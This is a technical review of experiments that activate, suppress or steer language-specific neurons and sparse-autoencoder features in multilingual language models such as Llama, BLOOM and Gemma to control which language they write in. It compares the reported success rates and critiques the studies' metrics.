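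BLOOM wasn't deliberately trained on German, though Kojima and colleagues suggest that some slipped into its training data by accident. Activating the German neurons of BLOOM-1.7B raised the share of outputs classified as German from 0 to 86 per cent. The printed samples, however, are strings of German function words, real nouns and invented ones, with little grammar. One contains the phrase "der Bundeswehr und der Bundesverwehr", in which the second noun doesn't exist. A classifier that relies on words and short letter sequences can easily label this as German. Activating the neurons seems to be enough to make BLOOM produce German-looking tokens, but it can't give the model a command of German that it didn't acquire in training.

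Changing more neurons helps only up to a point. Kojima and colleagues varied the number of neurons they took from each end of the ranking, and measured how closely the texts that passed as the target language resembled real sentences in that language. For Spanish in XGLM-564M, the success rate generally rose until they took between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons from each end, or about 1 to 9 per cent of the model's neurons in total. Beyond that range, the text degraded and finally collapsed, and the success rate fell too. They report the same tendency in their other models and languages.

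### Translating into an unnamed language

The same researchers then gave the models a prompt that asked for a translation of an English sentence "into a target language", included the sentence and ended with the words "Target Language:". This prompt called for a language other than English but favoured no particular one. Without intervention, Llama 2 7B typically copied the English sentence.

On 100 sentences from the FLORES-200 test set, activating the German neurons of Llama 2 7B raised the share of German outputs from 0 to 66 per cent. Activating the matching neurons for other languages raised the share from 4 to 77 per cent for Spanish, 1 to 76 for Chinese, 1 to 58 for French and 0 to 58 for Japanese. A slightly different wording of the request gave almost the same rates. The outputs were also real translations, with BLEU rising from 2.6 to 17.7 for German and from 4.1 to 21.5 for French.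 The unmodified model scores 32.8 when the prompt asks for German by name, so activating the German neurons achieved roughly half that score.

XGLM and BLOOM, which had done very well with an empty prompt, mostly failed here. XGLM-564M reached 38 per cent for German but no more than 3 per cent for any other language, and its BLEU score was zero throughout. With the German neurons active, it tended to write only the word "Deutsch", a sensible completion of a line beginning with "Target Language:". fastText probably counts this as German, but it is not a translation. BLOOM's German outputs were hardly better as translations.

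The order of the models has therefore reversed. Activating the same 2,000 neurons in Llama 2 7B produced German in 23 per cent of texts from an empty prompt and 66 per cent of translations, so the number of neurons can't be the main obstacle. The result more likely depends on how probable the target language was before activation. Suppose that activating the neurons raises the scores of German tokens by about 6.9 relative to English ones, which multiplies the odds of German against English by a thousand. The model will then write German about 9 per cent of the time if the odds start at 1 to 10,000, and about 91 per cent of the time if they start at 1 to 100.

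Llama 2 was trained mostly on English, and 83 of the 100 texts it generated from an empty prompt were in English. A request for a translation makes other languages much more likely, even if the model would not choose any of them without intervention. The Chinese result for the 13-billion-parameter version is consistent with this. On one test set, the model answered a request that named no target language in Chinese 57 per cent of the time without intervention, and 99 per cent of the time when the Chinese neurons were activated. For French and German, which it almost never produced without intervention, the same kind of intervention reached only 15 and 32 per cent on sentences from the same series of test sets. XGLM and BLOOM probably failed for a different reason, since small models of that generation were poor at following such requests.

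### Answering in the language of the question

LLaMA-2 70B often answered non-English questions in the wrong language, typically English. Tang and colleagues used activation to correct this. They had GPT-4 translate open-ended questions from the Vicuna set into six languages, then raised the neurons for each question's language to their average values on that language.

Activating the neurons raised the share of replies in the right language from 40 to 99 per cent for Indonesian, from 60 to 97 for Vietnamese and from 73 to 90 for French. The average across all six languages rose from 70 to 96 per cent. This is an impressive remedy for wrong-language replies, but a weak test of whether activating the neurons is enough on its own to set the output language. Each question was written entirely in the target language, so activation strengthened an existing cue, and the unmodified model already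 answered most questions in the right language.

Tang and colleagues also report a remarkable improvement in quality, but their figures give little support for it. On GPT-4's ten-point scale, the changes range from −0.13 for Vietnamese to +0.51 for Spanish and average +0.16. Silencing random neurons in the same model, which should not improve quality, raised the Indonesian score by 0.26, more than twice its gain from steering. Only the gains for Spanish and perhaps Chinese are large enough to distinguish from such changes. Steering also more than doubled the share of Indonesian replies but barely changed the Indonesian score, which suggests that GPT-4's scores depended little on the language of the answer.

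The study gives one example of switching between languages. Tang and colleagues asked the model in Spanish how to improve one's time management, while suppressing its Spanish neurons and activating its Chinese ones. The model gave fluent, relevant advice in Chinese, except for the first word, which was the English "Time". This shows that such a switch is possible, but a single example can't establish a success rate or separate the effect of activating the Chinese neurons from that of suppressing the Spanish ones. It also doesn't show whether the switch works for other language pairs, and Chinese is one of the six languages for which LLaMA-2 70B needed the least help.

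### Answering in a different language from the question

*Language Arithmetics* tested this kind of switch systematically and calls it language forcing. The test used six short questions, such as "What is your name?" and "Where are you from?", in 21 languages. The prompt contained only the question and the letter "A" for the answer. The experimenters activated the neurons of a target language in Llama 3.1 8B and used fastText to check whether the answer was in that language. In half of the conditions, they also set the neurons of the question's language to zero.

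The experiment compared three of the ways to activate neurons: replacing their activations with the target mean, adding that mean, and adding the difference between it and the mean on the other twenty languages. The table shows the percentage of answers in the target language when LAPE selects the lowest-scoring 1 or 5 per cent of neurons.

| Method | Activation only, 1% | Activation only, 5% | With suppression, 1% | With suppression, 5% |
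|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 23.1 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 42.8 |
| Difference of means | 28.5 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 51.2 |
| Addition | 30.5 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 55.4 |

Suppressing the neurons of the question's language adds 10 to 14 points in every row, as expected if the question makes the model more likely to answer in that language. The German question "Wie geht es dir heute?" ("How are you today?") makes a German answer likely, and activating the Japanese neurons has to overcome that tendency. With the Japanese neurons activated and the German ones suppressed, the model answered in Japanese that it was well.

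*Language Arithmetics* argues that addition works better because it is less destructive. This may explain why addition beats replacement, but not why it beats the difference of means, which also adds a constant and leaves the differences between tokens intact. These two methods differ only in the size of the constant, so addition may have done better because its constant was a more effective size. Nobody tuned the strength of each method separately for this comparison.

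Even the best combination fails in almost half of the cases. Success was highest for languages with plenty of training data, such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, and lower and less consistent for languages that probably appeared less often in the training data. The number of neurons doesn't explain the difference. Korean, one of the easiest targets, has 1,484 neurons at the 5 per cent setting, fewer than any other language except English, while Maltese has 5,043. *Language Arithmetics* suggests that the model's representations of languages with little data are weaker or less distinct. The German that BLOOM produced from an empty prompt is an extreme example of this limit.

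Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. A classifier can easily recognize Chinese, Korean and Japanese from their scripts alone. Danish and Norwegian are harder to tell apart, and a short answer such as "Jeg kommer fra Norge" ("I come from Norway") is correct in both, so a model that has switched to Norwegian could count as a failure. The test also has only six questions for each of the 420 combinations of a question language and a different target language, with one answer per question because the model always picked its most likely token. The rate for a single combination can therefore only move in steps of about 17 points, although the overall averages rest on many answers.

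### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

A steering experiment can also avoid free text altogether. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, gave three small models incomplete factual sentences and compared the probabilities of the right answer in two languages. After "Dublin is the capital city of", for instance, the answer could be "Ireland" or the Chinese name of the country. If $k$ is the language of the sentence and $l$ the language to steer towards, they computed

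$$\delta = \log p(\text{answer}_l) - \log p(\text{answer}_k)$$

with and without the intervention. Their Language Steering Shift is the share of sentences for which $\delta$ went up.

When Rahmanisa and colleagues replaced the values of the neurons that LAPE selects with high or median values from text in the target language, the score averaged more than 90 per cent, and it was 100 per cent for many language pairs. The main exception was steering from Indonesian to Malay, which scored close to 50 per cent in most settings. A change unrelated to language would raise $\delta$ about half the time, so a score near 50 per cent suggests no steering. They attribute this to the similarity of the two languages.

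A high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because any increase in $\delta$ counts, however small. If the probability of the Chinese answer rises from one in a million to two in a million and that of the English answer stays the same, the sentence counts as a success, although the model would still write "Ireland" almost every time. Even suppressing the English neurons by setting them to zero on Indonesian sentences, which should make English less likely, scored 84 to 100 per cent for steering towards English. This is probably because many of these neurons have negative values on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raises them slightly.

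Their translation results are better evidence, because the models had to write text. Rahmanisa and colleagues repeated the translation task on six newer models without naming the target language. In SeaLLMs-v3 7B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, activating the French neurons raised BLEU from 0.3 to 25.0, and activating the Indonesian neurons raised it from 0.5 to 26.9. Without intervention, the model scores 30.5 and 30.0 when the prompt names these languages, so activating the neurons works nearly as well as naming the language. Activation hardly helped Gemma 2 9B in several languages. Its Indonesian score rose from 0.3 to 0.5, but it reaches 17.9 when the prompt asks for Indonesian, so a lack of ability in the language can't explain the low score.

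### Results from 2026

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports the highest success rates. The researchers set the target language's neurons to their average activation on that language and the source language's neurons to their average activation on the other languages. With neurons selected by LAPE, 99.8 per cent of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B were in the target language, averaged over Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Spanish and French. The rate was 100 per cent for SmolLM3-3B and 97 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Neurons selected by the study's own rule worked about as well.

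*Language Arithmetics* reported a success rate of only 35.7 per cent for the same Llama model with LAPE, replacement and suppression. Several differences could explain this. Its 21 languages include some for which the model has little data, and it suppressed neurons by setting them to zero instead of their average on other languages. The lists of neurons also differ, because LAPE always selects 1 per cent of the neurons in total. When it divides them among seven languages, French gets 822 instead of 269. A success rate therefore depends on the whole set-up, including the languages compared, and not just on the model or the selection rule.

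A second experiment in the 2026 study varied which English neurons the intervention used. With the 61 English neurons from LAPE, switching from other languages into English worked in 97 per cent of cases, but switching out of English worked in only 1 per cent. Using English neurons with negative averages on English text raised the rate for switching out of English to 75 per cent. The neurons that are enough to switch a model into English are therefore not necessarily the ones an experimenter must change to switch it out. LAPE's neurons almost always succeeded in the first experiment but almost always failed to switch the model out of English in the second, so the details of the task evidently matter a great deal.

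Much smaller interventions seem unlikely to work. Arora and colleagues searched for neurons related to language while the model produced antonyms in several languages. They found many throughout the model, but none that controlled the output language by itself. Some may have narrower functions, such as producing words of a certain part of speech in one language. On this view, activating a few hundred neurons works because their small effects in favour of one language's tokens add up.

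The effect also depends on which layer's neurons are activated. Rahmanisa and colleagues activated the neurons of one layer at a time in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Their score was highest for layer 19 and lowest for layer 10, with good results from layer 15 almost to the end. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that suggests the same pattern, since representations of the output language are most distinct in the later layers. Neurons there are close to the output and can directly raise the scores of particular tokens.

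### A choice that the prompt leaves open

None of the prompts in these experiments fixed the output language. An empty prompt is compatible with any language, and a request for a translation into "a target language" is compatible with any language except English. A question in German suggests a German answer but doesn't require one. Under these conditions, activating a small set of neurons is often enough to determine the output language, and in capable models the result can be a correct translation or a relevant answer. This is very unlikely to be a fluke, because the evidence comes from different models, selection rules and research groups. It isn't a general rule, however, since the method failed in Llama 2 with an empty prompt and in Gemma 2 in translation.

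The experiments can't show how long the neurons must stay activated. A model that has already written "Ich komme aus" will normally continue in German because its own words are part of the context. In *Neural FOXP2*, Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a model's default language in the first three tokens it produces. They add up the probabilities of all tokens of a language such as Hindi and subtract those of all English tokens. When the prompts mentioned no language, English tokens had a higher total probability than Hindi, Spanish, French or German tokens.

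If the output language is determined that early, the activated neurons may only need to influence the first few tokens. Neurons that promote common German sentence openings could do this without representing German more broadly. The experimenters held the neurons at their new values for the whole text, so their results are compatible with both possibilities. Ending the intervention after three tokens would be a simple way to test this.

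Saha and colleagues also doubt that individual neurons are the right thing to change. A neuron can encode topic and style along with language, so they instead steer features that a separate network has learned to extract from the model's internal state. They worry more about side effects than about whether changing neurons switches the language, and most of the neuron experiments measured side effects poorly or not at all.

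It is also unclear how strongly activating the neurons pushes the model toward the target language. When nothing in the prompt opposes that language, a modest change in the odds can look like complete control. An instruction to answer in Japanese would make German very unlikely from the first token, and activating the German neurons would have to overcome those odds.

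## Activating the neurons when the prompt names a language

People who want an answer in a particular language usually ask for it, but asking doesn't always work. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* notes that even leading models can drift from the requested language into one with more training data, especially in long texts and during reasoning. An explicit request also makes for a harder test of language neurons, because activating neurons for a different language has to overcome the request. Activating neurons for the requested language should help the model comply.

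### Neurons against the request

Kojima and colleagues repeated their translation experiment on Llama 2 7B with a prompt that asked for German instead of "a target language". Without intervention, 96 per cent of the outputs were in German. Activating the Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese neurons produced the corresponding language in at most 3 per cent of cases, compared with 58 to 77 per cent when the prompt did not name a language. When the prompt asked for Japanese, activating the German, Spanish or French neurons had just as little effect, but activating the Chinese neurons had a larger one.

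Kojima and colleagues suggest that naming a language in the prompt activates its neurons automatically, which may offset the effect of activating another language's neurons. The starting odds could also explain the result, as they could with the empty prompt. A request for German may make French so unlikely that even multiplying its odds by a thousand is not enough. Both explanations could be true, since the German neurons may be part of what makes German so likely. Suppressing them while activating the French ones would show how much they hinder the switch to French.

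In the same experiment, activating the neurons lowered BLEU even when the prompt named the target language. With the German neurons active and a prompt that asked for German, the share of German outputs rose from 96 to 99 per cent, but BLEU fell from 32.8 to 24.4. For Japanese, the share stayed near 100 per cent and BLEU fell from 24.3 to 19.7. Almost all outputs were in the requested language with or without activation, so the lower scores must come from worse translations. One likely cause is that holding 2,000 values constant erases the differences between tokens. The experiment had no control that held 2,000 random neurons constant, so it can't show whether disturbing language neurons is especially harmful.

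### Neurons in support of the request

*Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the more useful case, in which the prompt names the language whose neurons are activated. The study used four models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. For each of six languages, the models answered 400 questions from the Dolly dataset and summarized 888 news articles from the XL-Sum dataset. The prompts were in English and named the output language, as in "Answer the following question in Japanese."

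Xie and colleagues selected and activated neurons as Kojima and colleagues did, taking 1,000 from each end of the average-precision ranking. The table shows the percentage of responses that were not in the requested language, before and after activation.

| Model | Task | Japanese | Chinese | Spanish | French | Hindi | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Questions | 28 → 22 | 43 → 30 | 1 → 4 | 12 → 10 | 28 → 24 | 15 → 9 |
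| Llama 2 Chat 13B | Questions | 19 → 16 | 44 → 36 | 0 → 1 | 3 → 4 | 13 → 10 | 17 → 11 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Questions | 7 → 2 | 14 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | Questions | 72 → 25 | 6 → 10 | 10 → 6 | 9 → 5 | 39 → 45 | 19 → 15 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Summaries | 100 → 98 | 100 → 99 | 56 → 51 | 70 → 69 | 100 → 100 | 33 → 18 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | Summaries | 4 → 10 | 18 → 31 | 6 → 5 | 7 → 6 | 96 → 97 | 17 → 28 |
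| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Summaries | 3 → 2 | 3 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | Summaries | 85 → 46 | 84 → 83 | 10 → 16 | 25 → 11 | 57 → 63 | 13 → 34 |

Activation reduced wrong-language output in 29 of the 48 cases and increased it in 13. Xie and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.83 per cent, but the figures in their table average 2.5 percentage points. Their Japanese-language follow-up, *言語ニューロン介入は非目標言語の出力を抑制できるか？* (謝, 金 and colleagues, 2026), leaves out Indonesian and gives an average of 3.0, which agrees with its table. Most of the reduction across the 48 cases comes from BLOOMZ on Japanese, where wrong-language output fell by 47 points on questions and 39 on summaries. The average reduction in the other 46 cases was 0.8 points.

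The average understates the effect on Llama 3 because in most cases the model had almost no wrong-language output to correct. On Japanese and Chinese questions, where it did have some, activation cut wrong-language output by at least half. Activation helped least with Llama 2 Chat 7B's summaries in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. The model wrote none of these in the requested language, and activating the neurons corrected at most 2 per cent of them.

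Small differences in the table may not be reliable. When Xie and colleagues varied the number of neurons, their run with the standard 2,000 gave 11 per cent wrong-language output for Llama 3's Japanese summaries, compared with 2 per cent in the main experiment. The 2025 paper's list of languages used to select the neurons does not include Hindi or Indonesian, though the follow-up's list includes Hindi.

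The net changes also combine gains and losses. In Llama 2 Chat 7B, activating the Japanese neurons switched 20 per cent of the answers to the right language and 16 per cent to a wrong one. In the 13B version, activating the Chinese neurons corrected the language of 9 per cent of the summaries but made 23 per cent fail the language check. Some of these failures may be mixed or garbled text rather than text in another language, because a text also fails if fastText scores the requested language below 0.5.

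Xie and colleagues tried several variations, none of which helped consistently. Changing more neurons steadily improved BLOOMZ's Japanese summaries but made Llama 2 Chat 13B's Chinese ones worse. Leaving out neurons shared with English and setting the English neurons to zero raised wrong-language output in Llama 3's Chinese summaries from 4 to 38 per cent. The prompts were in English, so zeroing the English neurons may have impaired the model's understanding of the request.

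### More probable, but still not first

Xie and colleagues give two reasons for the weak results. Activation makes tokens of the requested language more probable, but often not probable enough to be chosen. It also changes the content of the answer. An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose someone asks a model in English to name the capital of Australia in Japanese, and its next token has the following probabilities, in per cent:

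| Next token | Before | Neurons activated | Twice the effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" in English | 80 | 52 | 9 |
| "Canberra" in Japanese | 4 | 26 | 45 |
| "Sydney" in Japanese | 1 | 13 | 45 |
| All other tokens together | 15 | 10 | 2 |

Activating the Japanese neurons raises the score of the Japanese word for Canberra by 2.3, which multiplies its odds against the English word by 10. It raises the score of the Japanese word for Sydney by 3.0, which multiplies its odds by 20. The neurons can affect the two words differently because each neuron has its own fixed ranking of the vocabulary. The combined probability of the two Japanese words rises from 5 to 39 per cent, but a model that always picks the most probable token still writes "Canberra" in English. Doubling the effect on the scores switches the output to Japanese, but the Japanese word for Sydney is then as likely as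 the Japanese word for Canberra.

To test the first reason, Xie and colleagues examined the 20 most probable tokens at each step, with and without activation. They counted the tokens in the requested language and recorded the rank of the most probable one. For Japanese summaries in Llama 2 Chat 7B, most changes favoured Japanese, yet 98 per cent of the summaries remained in the wrong language. The models always picked the most probable token, so moving a token from tenth place to second, for example, did not change which one they picked.

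*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) suggests that the gap is often small. It examined points where Qwen3-8B could have switched language because a token in another language was among the candidates for sampling. That token ranked first in 57 per cent of these cases, but a token in the right language was among the top three in 99 per cent. Modest activation of the language neurons might be enough at such points. A model that writes a whole summary in English despite a request for Japanese may need much stronger activation.

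The evidence for the second reason is weaker. Xie and colleagues point out that Llama 3 answered more of the Japanese questions in Japanese after activation, but its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, stayed at 0.14. Only an extra 5 per cent of the answers were in Japanese, however, so even if those answers had scored zero in English, switching them to Japanese would have raised the average by less than 0.01.

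They also compared individual answers with the reference before and after activation, using a measure of meaning that works across languages. In Llama 3, 19 per cent of the Japanese answers came closer to the reference and 18 per cent moved further away. In Llama 2 Chat 7B, 31 per cent improved and 7 per cent got worse. These results confirm that activation affects content, but they do not show that it usually harms it. Changing a single early token can change the rest of an answer, so changing random neurons might have a similar effect. The fall in BLEU that Kojima and colleagues measured is better evidence of harm, because nearly all of their translations were in the right language before and after activation.

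### Combining a request with steering

A request in the prompt and an intervention on the model's activations can work well together if the intervention is strong enough. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks down the residual stream into many features, only a few of which are active at any one token. They gave the model a passage and a question in English, asked for an answer in German, Spanish or Chinese, and added the vector of a single language-specific feature to the residual stream.

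| Requested language | Request only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36 | 38 | 84 |
| Spanish | 29 | 80 | 95 |
| Chinese | 20 | 82 | 96 |

The figures are percentages of answers in the requested language. The German result in particular is what one would expect if the two effects add up and neither alone is enough to rank German tokens first in most cases. Among answers in the right language, the two methods together gave about the same share of correct answers as the request alone for German and Spanish, and a somewhat lower share for Chinese. Each row is based on 100 questions, and Zwirner and colleagues report only the best of three features, which probably makes steering look slightly better than it is.

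The researchers didn't activate neurons under a prompt that named the language, but they compared the two methods in translation. Naming the language in the prompt produced that language in 81 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the language. Activating neurons under a prompt that named no language produced the target language in 1 to 80 per cent.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) found the opposite order in a different task. It tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, using a score out of 100 that combines whether the answer is in the right language with how relevant it is. Activating neurons selected with LAPE scored 80.1 on average, while adding a request such as "Respond in German" to the question scored 67.7. About 3 points of this 12-point gap come from English alone, where the request scored a strangely low 7.1. Activating neurons did much worse than the request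 in several languages with little training data, such as Maltese, where it scored 20.8 and the request scored 68.7. The benchmark didn't test the two methods together.

Other methods shift the whole residual stream instead of individual neurons. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) report in *ReCoVeR the Target Language* that vectors for whole languages reduce wrong-language output while preserving task performance, including when the prompt explicitly requests a language. The control method in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* computes the smallest shift that moves the model's internal state into the region for the target language, and makes no change if the state is already there. A method like this could avoid damaging translations that would have been in German anyway, though the study tested it on text generation without a prompt.

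### Neurons that promote the wrong language

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) achieved a much larger reduction in wrong-language output by changing only 100 neurons in Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English when asked a question in another language. Their experiment is not directly comparable to that of Xie and colleagues because their prompts were written in the desired language but generally did not name it, and because they suppressed neurons instead of activating them.

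Nie and colleagues studied confusion points, the places in an answer where a token in an unintended language first appears. They replaced the token there with the one chosen by a version of the same model with multilingual instruction tuning, and the share of lines in the right language rose from 40 to 73 per cent. A single token can therefore determine the language of much of the text after it.

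They then looked for neurons that contribute to the switch. For each neuron, they calculated how much its output raises the log probability of the token $w$ at the confusion point:

$$\mathrm{Imp} = \log p(w \mid h + A + v) - \log p(w \mid h + A)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream entering the layer, $A$ is the layer's attention output and $v$ is the neuron's contribution. The most important neurons were concentrated in the last layers. But some of them may be needed for answers in any language, so Nie and colleagues calculated the same scores for the multilingual version and selected the 100 neurons whose importance had fallen the most. Setting them to zero raised the share of lines in the right language from 36 to 78 per cent, averaged over 14 languages other than English.

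Unlike LAPE and average precision, this method selects neurons by their effect on a particular error, and a neuron can have a large effect on that error without being active mainly on English. Zeroing the 100 neurons with the highest total importance reached 67 per cent, but zeroing the 100 most often ranked among the 300 most important had no effect. Zeroing 100 influential neurons therefore does not in itself reduce wrong-language output.

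Suppressing neurons that promote English may also be gentler than activating Japanese ones. In the example above, dividing the odds of the English word by 25 would put the Japanese word for Canberra ahead of the English one and keep it ahead of Sydney. Nie and colleagues found small side effects on average. Accuracy fell from 46.4 to 44.9 per cent on a test of logical inference and barely changed on sentiment classification, although inference accuracy in Vietnamese fell by 9 points.

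The edited model comes within ten points of the multilingually tuned one in only four of the 14 languages, so they are too generous in describing the result as on par with multilingual tuning for most languages. The tuned model exceeds 93 per cent in every language, while the edited one reaches only 50 per cent in Japanese and 40 in Korean. The method also needs a tuned version of the model to find the neurons, and anyone who has one could use it instead. The method is mainly useful as evidence about how the error arises. Nobody has yet tested whether neurons selected this way would also help when an English prompt asks for Japanese.

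### Overriding the request with a single vector

Changing a model's activations can override the prompt's request for a language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, did this in Gemma 3 4B by copying one vector between two prompts. Each prompt contained five example translations and a sentence to translate, and ended with the name of the target language and a colon. One prompt might ask for a translation from Kashmiri into Chinese, which the model does badly, and the other for a translation from Hindi into English, which it does well. Qian and Scherrer took the residual stream after one layer at the final colon of the prompt requesting English, and wrote it into the same place in the prompt requesting Chinese.

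The copied vector had little effect before layer 15 of 34. At layer 16, the output abruptly switched to English, although the prompt still said "Chinese:" and all its examples were translations into Chinese. Across six pairs of prompts in which the replaced request was for Chinese, Russian or Norwegian Nynorsk, 68 to 94 per cent of outputs were in English. A vector from a different sentence, or an average over many sentences, worked as well as one from a translation of the same sentence, so the switch does not depend on the content.

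Qian and Scherrer also tried to produce the switch with sparse-autoencoder features. They identified the language-related features by hand, usually three to seven per layer, then removed those of the original language, added those of English, or did both. Steering with whole vectors produced English in 76 to 97 per cent of outputs, while steering with the features left the share of English at its usual 0 to 5 per cent. Using up to 100 features or steering four times as strongly did not help.

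This seems to contradict Zwirner and colleagues, who switched the language with a single feature, but they steered towards languages other than English and had the most success in the later layers. Qian and Scherrer intervened at one position, and only during the first step of generation. Their features also captured the switch to English poorly, with the top 50 accounting for only about half of the difference between the two prompts' average vectors at layers 15 and 16, compared with 80 per cent at layer 13. The failure therefore shows only that these features were inadequate at this point, and another small set of features or neurons might still work.

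The results partly held in two other models. In Qwen3.5 9B, whole vectors produced English in 50 to 79 per cent of outputs, and the features again produced almost none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the switch was more gradual and began earlier. Qian and Scherrer didn't run the feature test on Llama because the available autoencoder reconstructed the model's internal state too poorly.

The experiment doesn't show that the model chooses its output language at layer 16. A vector copied into an earlier layer may fail because later layers read the word "Chinese" again from the rest of the prompt. Qian and Scherrer say that their method shows what information a vector can supply at a given layer, not where the model computes it. The copied vector probably also carries the request for English from the other prompt. If so, the experiment replaces one request with another and doesn't show how the model turns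 a request into a choice of language.

The switch at layer 16 is also specific to English and perhaps a few other languages with plenty of training data. For most other target languages, copied vectors took effect only at layers 22 to 24, and less often. They switched 44 per cent of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12 per cent from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 per cent from Ukrainian to Russian. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the middle layers favour English by default and that the later layers determine the specific language.

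Their reading of the model's intermediate predictions supports this. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose to 47 per cent at layer 22 and fell to 3 per cent by the end. Nie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3. In successful answers, tokens of the right language overtook English ones only in the last few layers, while in unsuccessful answers English stayed ahead.

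The choice may therefore be spread over many layers, with English as the default unless later layers override it. This would explain why switching to English is easier than switching to other languages, and why suppressing a few late neurons that promote English can work so well. Copying a vector does not show that language neurons make the choice, because it replaces all 2,560 numbers in the residual stream at one position, including the combined output of every attention part and every neuron in the layers below. One could measure how much of the switch comes from the English neurons by copying only their contribution.

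## Suppressing the neurons: is the language lost, and only that language?

Suppressing a language's neurons tests whether the model needs them for that language and whether it can still handle other languages without them. In the first suppression experiments, switching off very few neurons greatly impaired the models. It is less clear exactly which abilities the models lost and how much their performance in other languages dropped.

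### Zeroing one language's neurons at a time

Tang and colleagues set each language's LAPE neurons to zero in turn and measured perplexity in every language. In LLaMA-2 7B, perplexity rose mainly for the language whose neurons they had zeroed, and the pattern was the same in other models, including BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. The selection rule mattered, because when they computed the entropy from average activation values instead of firing rates, zeroing the Indonesian neurons also damaged Spanish. With LAPE, zeroing more French neurons raised perplexity sharply on French, and Spanish was the only other language that suffered much.

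The effects on free writing were less selective. LLaMA-2 70B answered open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the change in average grade relative to the intact model.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
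| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

Each language loses most when its own neurons are set to zero, which is good evidence that the labels are meaningful. But zeroing a language's neurons also hurts other languages. French loses slightly more than Spanish when the Spanish neurons are zeroed, and French and Spanish lose about as much as Vietnamese when the Vietnamese neurons are zeroed. On average, the target language loses 1.39 points and each of the others loses 0.63. Both averages are well above the changes of up to 0.26 produced by zeroing random neurons. The test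 had no English questions, so it doesn't show whether zeroing these neurons also hurts the model's dominant language.

### Damage to a language or a switch to another

A fall in these scores can mean that the model has become worse at French, or only that it has become more likely to write English. Perplexity rises in both cases. Suppose the intact model has a perplexity of 10 on French text, and suppression moves half of each French token's probability to English tokens at every step. The probability of the correct token halves, so perplexity doubles to 20, although the relative probabilities of the French tokens don't change. Perplexity could also rise to 20 if French tokens kept the same total probability but less of it went to the correct token.

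Recomputing the probabilities among just the French tokens could show whether the model lost its knowledge of French or merely its preference for it. If perplexity returned to 10, the model would have lost only the preference. This test would work better for Chinese than for French, because French shares many tokens with English.

GPT-4's grades are ambiguous in the same way, since a grader may mark down a fluent English answer to a Chinese question. Tang and colleagues report language accuracy for the activated model but not for the suppressed one. Their one printed example, the answer about climbing Mount Everest, shows signs of both a language switch and some loss of ability. It still describes an excited climber at the summit, so the model could process the question and produce a relevant answer. It drifts into Traditional characters and English, but it also garbles the mountain's name,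 which a change of language alone would not explain.

### Removing 0.13 per cent of the neurons

Zhao and colleagues reported the largest loss. They switched off about 0.13 per cent of the neurons in Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B (counting attention units as neurons) and had the models summarize news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The average ROUGE-L score, out of 100, fell from 26.6 to 0.4 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.2 in Mistral. When they switched off the same number of random neurons instead, the scores were 26.7 and 25.7.

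According to Zhao and colleagues, the models no longer produced meaningful content, so suppressing the neurons damaged the output rather than switching its language. The result shows that the models needed these neurons to summarize, but not that they needed them only for those languages, because the test did not include English. Their selection method does not compare languages, so the lists could include neurons that every language relies on.

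Their later experiments did include English and suppressed neurons in only some layers. On XQuAD, a reading comprehension test, suppressing the neurons in Vicuna's first eight layers reduced accuracy from 53.9 to 46.0 per cent in the other languages and only from 57.5 to 56.5 in English. Suppressing those in the middle layers reduced it to 38.6 in the other languages and 40.9 in English. Only the neurons in the early layers are therefore quite selective for the other languages, although the same rule identified both groups.

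Zhao and colleagues chose eight layers after trying several numbers on the Chinese part of XQuAD, because eight reduced performance most in Chinese and least in English. The Chinese score fell by 10.6 points with eight layers but by 0.4 with six. The Chinese result is therefore not an independent test, though the German score fell nearly as much with the same setting.

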